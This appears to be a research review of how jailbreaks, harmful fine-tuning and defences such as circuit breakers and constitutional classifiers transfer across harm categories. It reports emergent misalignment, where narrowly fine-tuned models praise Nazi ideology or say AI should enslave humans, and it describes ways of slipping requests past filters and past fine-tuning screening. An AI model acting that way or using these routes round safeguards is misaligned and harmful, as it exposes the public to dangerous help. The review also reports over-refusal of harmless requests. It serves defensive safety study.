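*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) also uses shared activations to explain why the same jailbreak works on different models. Angell et al. applied 33 types of attack to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts from each of 20 open models. They then scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

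When a prompt worked on one model, its strength, meaning its average score on that model, predicted whether it would work on another. So did how similarly the two models represented 10,000 harmless requests, judged by which requests each model placed close together. Strength was a good predictor for every pair of very similar models and for some dissimilar pairs.

Angell and colleagues then made models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. In one of three pairs, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more effective against the model it had imitated. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, not only gaps in safety training. The imitation may have changed more than the representations, but the experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation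 alone.

The part about strength could plausibly apply to categories too. As in the example with the −2 and −6 attacks, an attack that reliably gets detailed answers about hate probably has a better chance on weapons than one that barely works. Ball and colleagues' finding that some suffixes work on many requests and others on few also supports this. But Angell and colleagues measured strength separately for each combination of attack and request, so some of strength's predictive power may come from requests that almost any model will answer, which would reveal little about the attack.

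The part about similarity is harder to apply within a single model. A model is perfectly similar to itself, so the theory would predict easy transfer to every category and could not explain why some take longer to break. The relevant comparison is between the model's representations of, for example, hate requests and weapons requests. When Ball and colleagues compared individual requests in this way, similarity explained little of whether a suffix that worked on one request also worked on another.

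## Training a model to misbehave in one category: how far the damage spreads

An attacker who can change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, doesn't have to disguise each harmful request. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model on their own computers. Some companies also sell *fine-tuning*, in which a customer supplies examples and the company trains a private copy of its model on them.

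A jailbreak prompt has to work again on every new request, and the developer can train the next version of the model to resist it. An attacker who retrains the model changes how it responds to all later requests. The developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and anyone who runs it privately faces no filters. If a company instead sells fine-tuning as a service, it keeps control of the altered model, so it can inspect the training data, test the result and leave its filters on.

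A weak category could help this attacker if training on it also loosened refusals elsewhere.

### Eight requests from one category

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) tested whether training a model to give harmful answers in one category makes its answers more harmful in others. The study used Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and six training categories: criminal activities, deception, fundamental rights, privacy, security risks, and violence and extremism. For each category, the researchers trained a separate copy of each model, rewarding it for harmful answers to just eight requests. They then gave every copy requests from 16 categories, and a language model scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most harmful.

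The copies averaged about 4.6 across all the categories and scored only slightly higher on the one they had trained on. Scores were high nearly everywhere, so neither the source nor the target category made much difference. In the AnchorRep matrix, by contrast, suffixes worked far better on some target categories than on others.

The main exception was training on privacy, which spread less widely. Kabir and Tiganj don't explain why. Perhaps the original models already answered many privacy requests, as the models in the MLCommons benchmark did. Rewarding a model for answers it would have given anyway may not weaken its refusals much. If so, a very weak category is a poor place for an attacker to start. But the exception could also be due to chance, because eight requests are a small sample and the researchers don't report repeated training runs.

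Researchers at Microsoft (2026) found that training on a single, fairly mild request for misinformation made 15 open models more willing to answer harmful requests. They show results by category for one of these models, GPT-OSS 20B, which became more vulnerable in every category of SORRY-Bench.

A high harmfulness score doesn't guarantee that an answer would work. Kabir and Tiganj checked this on copies trained with 64 requests from mixed categories. In a separate test, the Qwen copy complied with 74% of requests but gave compliant and valid answers to only 56%. For the Llama copy, the figures were 81% and 66%. The original models gave compliant and valid answers to about 20%, so the training did weaken safety, but by less than the near-perfect harmfulness scores suggest.

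The retrained copies also made things up. When asked about things that don't exist, the Llama copy answered as if they were real 97% of the time, up from 16% before training. Someone asking it about weapons could therefore get a confident but invented answer. These inventions aren't a dependable protection against misuse, because further training cut the rate to 2% without making the model safe again.

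### What the training damaged

Zhao and colleagues had found separate internal signals for recognising harm and for refusing, so the training could have damaged either one. Kabir and Tiganj asked the copies trained on mixed categories to judge harmful requests instead of answering them. The copies trained with rewards rated the requests about as harmful and as deserving of refusal as the original models did.

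The researchers then told the models to consider whether a request was unsafe before answering it. They ran the same test on copies trained to imitate harmful answers. These are the average harmfulness scores:

| Model and training | Asked directly | Told to reflect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rewarded | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama, rewarded | 5.00 | 2.70 |
| Qwen, imitation | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama, imitation | 4.9 | 2.5 |

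The rewarded Qwen model went from complete compliance to the lowest possible score with no change to its weights. Reward training seems to have left the model's ability to recognize harmful requests mostly intact but weakened the link between recognizing them and refusing them. Many harm categories share that link, so weakening it by training on requests about deception would also weaken refusals of requests about violence.

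Kabir and Tiganj conclude that imitation training does deeper damage than reward training, and that the resulting models barely respond to reflection. This conclusion fits Qwen but not Llama, whose imitation-trained copy ended up slightly safer than the rewarded one. Imitation training did severely damage Llama's general abilities, cutting its score on a school mathematics test from 77% to 2%, while reward training left the score unchanged. The researchers caution that they didn't match the intensity of the two kinds of training, which may account for part of the difference.

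An instruction to reflect wouldn't stop someone who runs the model privately, since they could leave it out. A company hosting a customer's fine-tuned model could add the instruction, but the experiment didn't cover customers who train the model to ignore it.

Copies trained on different categories were also more similar internally to one another than to the original model. Kabir and Tiganj take this as evidence that all the training led to a shared unsafe state. The comparison didn't include a copy trained the same way on harmless requests, so some of the similarity may come from the training method.

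An experiment that removed harmful behaviour provides better evidence of a shared mechanism. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified the weights that contributed most to harmful answers in one category, such as malicious software, and set them to zero, except for any that were important for ordinary tasks. This removed at most about 0.001% of the model's weights but greatly reduced harmful answers in almost every other category tested, even under strong jailbreaks. The researchers excluded requests that belonged to both the category used to find the weights and the category being tested, so overlap between subjects can't easily explain the result.

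### Emergent misalignment is a different kind of spread

Narrow training can also make a model misbehave when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, call this *emergent misalignment*. In their original 2025 experiment, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. When they then asked it harmless questions unrelated to programming, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before training. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

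The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so the result doesn't prove that training on one bad behaviour unlocks all the others, although it is often cited as proof. Betley and colleagues also tested models trained to comply with harmful requests, and these complied without becoming broadly malicious. An attacker who wants help with a weapon would gain little from a model that insults its user but refuses the request.

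The two effects aren't always so separate. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets, such as insecure code or bad financial advice, and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the training subject. On Ministral 3 14B, the share of harmful answers to dangerous requests rose by 58 percentage points on average. The increase was 26 points on Llama 3.3 70B and less on the other six models.

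Answers about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons changed much less, rising by 16 points on Ministral and by less than 8 on every other model. This is only weak evidence that the strongest category resists the damage, because the automated judges agreed poorly with a human on weapons answers. The weapons average also leaves out four of the 13 datasets, because too few weapons questions remained after the researchers removed those that overlapped with the training subjects. At least two of the missing datasets had above-average effects on other behaviours.

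The two newest models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, changed little overall. The researchers suspect that their training method reached less of Qwen3.8 because of its unusual design, so its result may be weak evidence about whether newer safety training resists the effect.

### When the misbehaviour stays narrow

When Betley and colleagues presented the insecure code as something the user had requested, for instance for teaching, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. They suggest that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent as well as from the code.

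How far the damage spreads also depends on similarity to the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 test questions lay from the training questions in the original model's internal representation. After training, the more distant questions drew less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation for single questions is probably weaker, because the researchers averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that gave the best result. They also found that training on material written as code caused about half as much misbehaviour as training on the same content written as advice.

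Other attempts to find what controls the spread have had mixed results. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule but couldn't keep the misbehaviour narrow without also weakening what the model learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that dividing a fixed amount of bad data among more subjects increased broad misbehaviour. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), even the length of the training answers can change the result, which is a reason to be careful with any single experiment.

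Misbehaviour that looks narrow may be broader but hidden from standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers asked for answers in a format resembling the training code, the rate was 22%, and on GPT-4.1 it was 31%. The teaching version of the insecure code also had a hidden effect on GPT-4.1, which appeared when the questions resembled the training requests.

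### Does it help to start with a weak category?

Training directly on a more serious category also seems to work. Violence and extremism was one of Kabir and Tiganj's six training categories, and they don't list it as an exception. Because the copies did slightly better on the category they had trained on, an attacker interested in a single subject would get slightly worse results by training on another. A weak category would give leverage only if its data were easier to get or more likely to pass a company's checks, or if training on it took less effort.

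The high price of weapons data matters mainly for imitation training, which needs sample answers. The reward training in these experiments needed harmful requests but no harmful answers. Writing eight questions about weapons costs almost nothing, so an attacker using reward training would save little by training on a weak category instead.

Training might show early progress sooner in a weak category, because a model that refuses every weapons request produces little that training can reward. Kabir and Tiganj don't compare how much training each category took, so this is a guess.

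Attackers may not need harmful training data. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which small amounts of harmless data weakened refusals. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports a related effect in WildGuard, a model that developers use as a safety filter. After further training on ordinary instructions, attacks succeeded more often in 14 of 22 categories. The success rate rose by 30 percentage points for hacking and 19 for hate, but barely moved for chemical and biological harm, where it had been zero. Ordinary training mainly hurt categories that were already weak, whereas Kabir and Tiganj's deliberate training to misbehave affected almost all categories. The type of model may also have mattered, because WildGuard is a filter and Kabir and Tiganj studied chat models.

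### Would weak-category data pass screening?

The best argument for leverage concerns companies that sell fine-tuning. A company could easily reject a file full of questions about nerve agents, but might accept one mild request for misinformation. Microsoft's result suggests training on that request could broadly damage a model's safety. But Microsoft's language-model tests used open models, which an attacker can retrain without anyone checking the data.

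Evidence from real services shows that screening misses a lot of harmful training data, but it doesn't show that screening misses more in weak categories. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, using data that included insecure code and recipes with poisonous ingredients. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), researchers ran datasets designed to damage a model's safety through OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks for harmful text. The tool flagged nothing in most of the datasets, and in one where it did flag some items, none of those were adversarial.

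If disguised data can pass a training service's screening whatever its subject, an attacker has less reason to choose a weak category. To test this, researchers would have to submit comparable datasets about hate, fraud and weapons to the same service, then record which ones it accepted and how each resulting model answered weapons requests.

A company can also test the finished model on every category, which would catch the broad compliance that Kabir and Tiganj found. Such testing would be less reliable for finding the hidden effects in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, where the models passed the standard questions and misbehaved only when a prompt resembled their training data.

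## Circuit breakers: whether hardening one category protects the others

Kabir and Tiganj weakened models in nearly every harm category by training them on eight requests from a single category. If protection spread as easily, a developer could protect a model against weapons requests by training it on hate examples, which are easy to get, and neglecting a category would matter less. One test of whether protection spreads used *circuit breakers*, a training method that disrupts a model's internal states when it starts to produce harmful content.

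### How circuit breakers work

Once a jailbreak gets past a model's refusal training, little stops the model from finishing the answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to block the answer itself. They reasoned that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write bomb-making instructions, whichever jailbreak the attacker uses.

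They began with two identical copies of a model, one frozen and one trainable, and two sets of text. One set contained harmful requests and answers, and the other mostly contained ordinary conversations. Both copies read the same text, and the training adjusted one of them to reduce two penalties:

- *on harmful text*, the cosine similarity between the two copies' activations, or zero if the similarity is negative
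- *on ordinary text*, the distance between the two copies' activations

The two copies start out identical, so the cosine similarity between their activations is 1. The first penalty falls to zero once the activations are at right angles. For example, if the frozen copy represents a harmful sentence as (3, 4), the trained copy could move it to (4, −3). The later layers then can't use the activations to continue the harmful answer. The second penalty keeps the model's behaviour on everything else close to the original. Training starts with all the weight on the first penalty and ends with equal weight on both.

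Llama 3 8B already refused most harmful requests, so processing them might not have put it into the harmful state the researchers wanted to disrupt. They therefore removed the requests from some of the harmful examples and kept only the answers. They also added refusals to the ordinary text so that the model would keep refusing harmful requests.

Training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The average share of harmful answers across plain requests and nine types of attack fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3. The training used none of these attacks, so the protection did extend to new types of attack.

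### Training on one category at a time

Zou and colleagues tested whether protection also spreads between subjects. They divided the harmful text into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six categories. They averaged the results over six conditions, including role-play and suffix attacks. The results form a transfer matrix for a defence, with the training category as the source.

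Each Llama 3 model was well protected in the category it was trained on. Training on the broad category of harmful and illegal activities protected the other categories better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. The researchers conclude that protection depends largely on how close the training category is to the one under attack. Changing the category affected Mistral less.

Some of the broad category's advantage may come from overlap. Hacking is illegal, so a collection of text about illegal activities probably includes some hacking, while a collection about hacking contains little about drugs or assault. The model trained on the broad category may have resisted cybercrime requests because its training data included examples of cybercrime.

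Orgad and colleagues excluded such overlap, but removing the weights behind harmful answers about malicious software, a narrow subject, also reduced harmful answers about hate and physical harm. This may be because removing weights disables something that many harmful answers need, whereas circuit breakers have to learn from examples which internal states to disrupt.

### Stronger attacks and harmless requests

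Zou and colleagues had tested an attack that alters the numbers representing the input inside the model instead of choosing real words. It succeeded on 15.7% of requests to the protected Mistral and 9.6% to the protected Llama 3. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) improved the attack's search and raised those rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they also collected several answers to each request and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful, both rates reached 100%.

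This attack needs full access to the model, and Schwinn and Geisler call it unrealistically strong as a test of closed systems. It also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness isn't unique to this defence. But Schwinn and Geisler mention early signs from other evaluators that simple handwritten jailbreaks could work too.

They give no results by category, but a success rate of 100% means that even the categories in the training data had no protection left. The matrix therefore describes how resistance to six fairly ordinary tests spreads between categories, and a category that looks safe in it may still be vulnerable to a more determined attacker. AnchorRep's defence had a similar limit, since it stopped existing suffixes much better than new ones.

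In a test of 500 real, harmless requests, circuit breakers also raised the share without a usable answer, from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3. These figures include garbled answers as well as refusals, because a model with circuit breakers can start an answer and then drift into meaningless text. Garbled text may be worse than a refusal for a user with an innocent question, because a refusal at least makes clear what happened.

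Orgad and colleagues found similar side effects after removing weights. Their models became more likely to refuse requests in general, including harmless questions about money. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. The researchers present the work as a source of insight, not as a defence ready for use.

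### A correction that worked across five categories

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, and adding an image to a harmful request can make the model answer when it would otherwise refuse. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* proposes a defence that removes this effect without retraining the model.

The researchers computed a *jailbreak direction*, which is the average activation on harmful requests the model answered minus the average on those it refused. For each new request, they measured how the image had shifted the activations. If the shift had a large enough component in the jailbreak direction, they subtracted that component. For example, suppose the image shifts the activations by (3, 1) and the jailbreak direction is (1, 0). The correction removes the 3 and leaves (0, 1), which still carries other information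 about the image.

They estimated the direction separately from each of five harm categories, using 50 answered and 50 refused requests, and tested it on the other four. These are the attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5 7B, in per cent, with a column for each source of the correction:

| Category attacked | No correction | From animal harm | From financial harm | From privacy | From self-harm | From violence | From whole dataset |
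|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal harm | 76.7 | – | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Financial harm | 90.7 | 25.4 | – | 19.8 | 24.6 | 21.8 | 23.3 |
| Privacy | 85.3 | 13.8 | 10.9 | – | 13.1 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| Self-harm | 80.0 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 9.5 | – | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Violence | 92.0 | 14.7 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 13.0 | – | 14.0 |

Financial harm was the hardest category to defend, whichever category the correction came from. The correction derived from self-harm did poorly on financial harm because that target was hard to defend, and it did as well as most of the other corrections on the remaining targets. The source category made little difference, since every single-category correction, averaged over the same four targets, came within 1.8 percentage points of the one estimated on the whole dataset.

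The researchers didn't test any correction on its own category, so the table can't show directly whether a category protects itself best. The last column gives a partial answer because its correction could draw on examples from the target category. That correction was never more than 2.5 points better than one from another category, so the target examples seem to have added very little.

Protection probably spread evenly because the model had already learned to refuse harmful requests on all five subjects. Many of its harmful answers warned that the activity was illegal or dangerous, which suggests that it still detected the harm but didn't refuse. The correction undoes part of the change caused by the image, which was similar for every subject. It can't make the model refuse requests it never learned to refuse, and it doesn't stop text-only jailbreaks.

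The defence had little effect on ordinary use, lowering LLaVA's score on one general test by half a point and leaving two others unchanged. An attack designed with full knowledge of the defence succeeded on at most 14 of 100 requests, compared with 12 for one designed without that knowledge. These results are encouraging, but so were the first tests of circuit breakers, and the researchers tried the method only on models with up to 19 billion parameters.

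### Categories with little or no training data

Most developers rely on refusal training, so it matters more whether refusals learned on some subjects extend to others. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) started with three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose refusals had already been removed. Across three sets of harmful requests, these models gave harmful answers 73% to 94% of the time. The researchers then trained them with preference optimisation on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, and sorted the training data and test requests by category.

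These are the percentages of harmful answers to plain requests after training, pooled over the three models. I have left out requests that were not clearly harmful:

| Harm category | Share of training data | Standard training | Staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activity | 26.1 | 21.6 | 2.6 |
| Physical harm | 12.2 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| Privacy | 10.0 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
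| Economic harm | 3.4 | 32.6 | 8.2 |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5 | 36.2 | 4.5 |
| Malicious software | 2.1 | 24.2 | 3.8 |
| Adult content | 2.1 | 19.3 | 9.3 |
| Political campaigning | 1.7 | 43.5 | 15.0 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3 | 42.3 | 18.7 |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After standard training, categories with less than 5% of the data had an average rate of 29.7%, compared with about 14% for the categories with more data in the table. Both are far below the starting rates, so either protection spread to the categories with little data or a few examples in those categories had a large effect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every category had some training data.

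The gap also doesn't have to come from the amount of data. Unqualified professional advice is a vague category, and a model might struggle with it even with many more examples. Child sexual abuse had the fewest examples, yet the model gave no harmful answers in that category. Illegal activity made up more than a quarter of the data, and the model still did worse on it than on adult content.

Protection may also look easier to spread than it is because the original developers had trained the starting models to refuse. Removing refusals can leave a model's ability to recognise harm intact, so new training on hate could restore its old refusals about fraud. A model that had never had safety training might gain less protection in the categories left out of the new training.

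Kumar and colleagues got much better results by changing the order of the training examples, using the same data and nearly the same amount of training. Their staged method starts with examples where the model's own answer is already close to the safe one, then moves to harder ones. The rate in thinly covered categories fell from 29.7% to 7.5%, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by one to three points. Much of the gap between categories under standard training therefore came from how the training used the examples, so collecting more examples isn't the only way to narrow it.

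A cleaner test left categories out completely, although it used a guard model, a separate program that labels requests as safe or unsafe. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) compares a guard trained on a full dataset with one trained after removing four topics. The scores below combine missed harms and false alarms, and 100 is perfect:

| Topic | Included in training | Left out |
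|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Copyright | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Three topics lost almost nothing when they were left out of training. Disinformation was an easy case because a similar category, harm caused by misinformation, stayed in the training data. Copyright has no similar category, and a request to reproduce a novel looks harmless unless the guard has learned that copying is the problem. Copyright was also the category that AnchorRep's defence failed to help, so it may have less in common with the other harms.

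A guard can flag a request as harmful without identifying the kind of harm. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half of the categories from the list given to guards and tested whether they could tell which unsafe content fell outside the remaining ones. Most guards did poorly. A developer who wants stricter treatment for weapons than for hate therefore can't rely on a general guard to identify content in a category that nobody has defined for it.

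### Does protection spread as far as damage?

The two seem to share some internal mechanisms. In the vision-language study, removing the jailbreak direction protected LLaVA, while adding it made the model answer 68% to 80% of the requests it had refused. Adding a random direction of the same size never changed more than 1.6% of them.

By one measure, protection transferred across categories better than attacks did. Each single-category correction achieved at least 97% of the whole-dataset correction's reduction on the same targets, while AnchorRep's suffixes from other categories were only 72% to 84% as successful as suffixes from the target category. These comparisons use different models and metrics, so the difference may mean little.

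But a defence has to hold every time, because an attacker needs only one success. The correction estimated on animal harm cut the success rate for financial harm from 90.7% to 25.4%, but ten independent tries at that lower rate would still give an attacker about a 95% chance of at least one success. A defence that loses a quarter of its strength in a new category may therefore fail against a persistent attacker, even though an attack with the same loss would still be useful.

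Training also seems to need less data to damage a model's safety than to protect it. Kabir and Tiganj needed only eight requests, whereas Kumar and colleagues' models still answered more than a third of harmful requests about fraud after training on thousands of examples. The staged method narrows that gap, and the two studies scored answers differently. A fair comparison would require training copies of one model, some to refuse and others to comply, with the same number of examples from each category, and then testing every copy on all the categories.

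Until someone runs that experiment, it is safer to assume that work on one category helps the others but can't replace work on them. A training mix should include some examples of every category, with extra attention to those that resemble nothing else in the data, such as copyright. Weapons needs its own examples too, because the vision-language test, the guard-model test and the refusal-training study all lacked a separate weapons category.

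The training data also needs harmless requests on the same subjects, or the developer may later have to weaken the refusals to keep the product usable. The right proportions are hard to infer from existing results because categories differ in difficulty as well as size. Developers could look for them by changing one category's share while holding the total amount of data fixed, and testing all categories each time.

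## Filters built for the most dangerous categories: whether separation stops the spread

Refusal training builds safety into the same network that reads the attacker's text, so one attack can weaken refusals on many subjects at once. A developer can also run a second model trained only to recognise text about one subject, such as chemical weapons. If the two models fail for different reasons, an attacker who has learned to break refusals on hate speech may be able to break them on weapons too, but would still have to find a way past the second model.

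### Why a jailbreak need not fool a filter

An *input filter* reads the request, and an *output filter* reads the answer as the main model writes it. Either can stop the exchange.

Wei and colleagues traced many jailbreaks to competing objectives, since the main model has to both follow instructions and refuse some requests. A filter only scores how likely text is to be harmful and has no instructions to follow, so a role-play prompt that gets the main model to answer in character should do little to lower the score. An output filter that sees only the answer is even better protected, because the attacker can influence it only through what the main model writes. If the main model puts working instructions for making a nerve agent in a story, those instructions are still in the text the filter scores.

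An attacker who practises on hateful requests learns nothing about a filter that covers only weapons, because those requests never trigger it. Suppose that getting past the safeguards on weapons takes 100 hours, with ten spent on the model's refusals and 90 on the filter. Even if practising on hateful requests took no time and removed all the work on refusals, the attacker would still need 90 hours for the filter. The attacker could use hateful requests to practise disguising answers, but harmless requests would work just as well.

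### Training a filter from written rules

The most detailed published account of such filters is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

The "constitution" is a set of written rules for what to block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked side includes buying or purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed side includes explaining household products and school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers to match the rules. The researchers then multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known types of jailbreak. They add ordinary conversations and train language models to tell harmful text from harmless. To cover a new danger, a developer can rewrite the rules and generate new examples.

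After every token, the output filter estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the scores run 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and the threshold is 0.7, the system stops the answer at the third token, so the lower fourth score has no effect. Training therefore gradually switches from the score at each token to the highest score so far, which for this answer would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8. The filter learns to raise its score only when the evidence is strong, because one false alarm ends the conversation.

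### What happened when people attacked it

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get a protected model to answer ten CBRN questions. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail of an unprotected model, no report had more than five successful answers.

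This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so nobody could have sold it. But a comparison on a sample of the testers' prompts separates the filters' contribution from that of the model's refusals:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% |

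Refusal training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would have worked on a model without it, and the filters stopped nearly all the rest. The attack success rate is low even without safety training because testers often changed a question's meaning to get it past the filters, so the answer no longer helped with the original question.

None of the successful reports involved well-known general jailbreaks, such as many-shot prompts. Those attacks work on many subjects when a model has no filters, so an attacker might reuse them from a weak category. Their absence is some evidence that the filters stop this kind of transfer, but nobody tested this directly by developing attacks on hate and counting how many worked on weapons with the filters on and off.

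Sharma and colleagues then built filters that needed less compute and covered only chemical weapons. They tested them with automated attacks that used techniques left out of the training data. The attack success rate fell from 86% to less than 5%. The starting rate was high because the researchers had kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. The filters refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Refusals rose more for harmless chemistry questions.

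Filters that cover more subjects seem to produce more false alarms. With the improved method and rules for all CBRN weapons, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%, more than four times the rate for chemical weapons alone. The two systems may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests why a developer might not want to build a strict filter for every harm category.

### The 2026 successor

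*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless text, so that the input filter missed it but the main model put it back together. They could also have the model write its answer in terms that looked innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the request.

Disguises like these can make the answers worse. Two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four options. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may therefore get much less competent help. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that does less damage.

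Their main fix was a filter that reads the answer together with the request. It worked better but used 50% more compute than the old pair of filters, so they put a lighter check in front of it. In the final version, that check is a *linear probe*, a simple formula that turns the main model's activations into a harm score. The probe adds almost no compute because the main model has already computed the activations. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model, and the system combines the two scores. The system refuses about 0.05% of traffic, or one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passes on.

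Each example used to train the probe has one label for the whole exchange. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turn harmful, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position in the text by the exponential of its score. If three positions score −3, −3 and 2, the last gets about 99% of the weight. The probe can then give the harmless opening a low score without a penalty.

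Testers attacked four designs, looking for jailbreaks that answered more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half of an unprotected model's detail:

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Such jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading request and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
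| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the new system uses less compute. If the old filters added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new system adds less than 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their false-alarm rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than their comparison suggests.

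The evidence that the new design is more secure is also weaker than the rates suggest. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the old design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The testing was still extensive, at an estimated 1,736 hours, and the one success took 30 hours to find. No jailbreak answered all eight questions.

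No one won the bounty for the third design in the table either, but experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A jailbreak may therefore exist even when no one wins a bounty, although the lack of a winner shows that it is hard to find.

### What counts as universal

The term "universal jailbreak" means different things in Anthropic's bounties and in government testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release, defines it most broadly in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, as a technique that works across a range of harm categories.

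| Tester | Requests the attack must cover | Quality it must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | All ten CBRN questions | Half the detail of an unprotected model |
| Cunningham and colleagues | All eight CBRN questions | Half the detail of an unprotected model |
| AISI | A range of harmful requests, sometimes across categories | Accuracy close to that of an unprotected model |

An attack could work on fraud, hate and hacking without winning Anthropic's bounty, and an attack that wins the bounty could be useless for fraud. Readers may therefore learn nothing about a model's weaker categories from a claim that it has "no known universal jailbreak".

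The bounties focus on one domain because of how Anthropic expects a weapon-maker to use a model. It expects a novice to need help with many steps and to be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, so an attack that works only occasionally would be of limited use. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this using their best tester's 60% success rate. If each of ten steps had an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%.

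Retries weaken that argument. Two independent tries at each step raise the chance of a complete set to about 17%. The attacker might also find a missing step in a textbook or get it from another model. But a novice may not know which steps to retry. Sharma and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration.

### Which subjects get their own filters

Developers concentrate dedicated protection on weapons of mass destruction and, increasingly, cyberattacks. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of developers' practices, treats these as the main extreme dangers from misuse by people outside governments. It lists monitoring as one of five kinds of safeguard, alongside data filtering, further training, limits on access and tests before release. The test results help developers set the conditions for releasing a model and design its other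 safeguards.

OpenAI rated both GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.6 models "High" for biological and chemical risk and added safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's filters as working in two stages. A fast filter detects conversations about dangerous subjects such as biology, and a second filter that uses more compute then examines them. Anthropic's first stage checks directly for harmful exchanges, so an ordinary biology question is more likely to pass without further examination.

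Requests about cyberattacks are probably harder to filter than requests about weapons of mass destruction. AISI points out that a category with few innocent uses is easier to defend, and security professionals have daily reasons to ask about software flaws. The models in *Defensive Refusal Bias* already refused to help many of them.

### Independent tests of guarded and unguarded subjects

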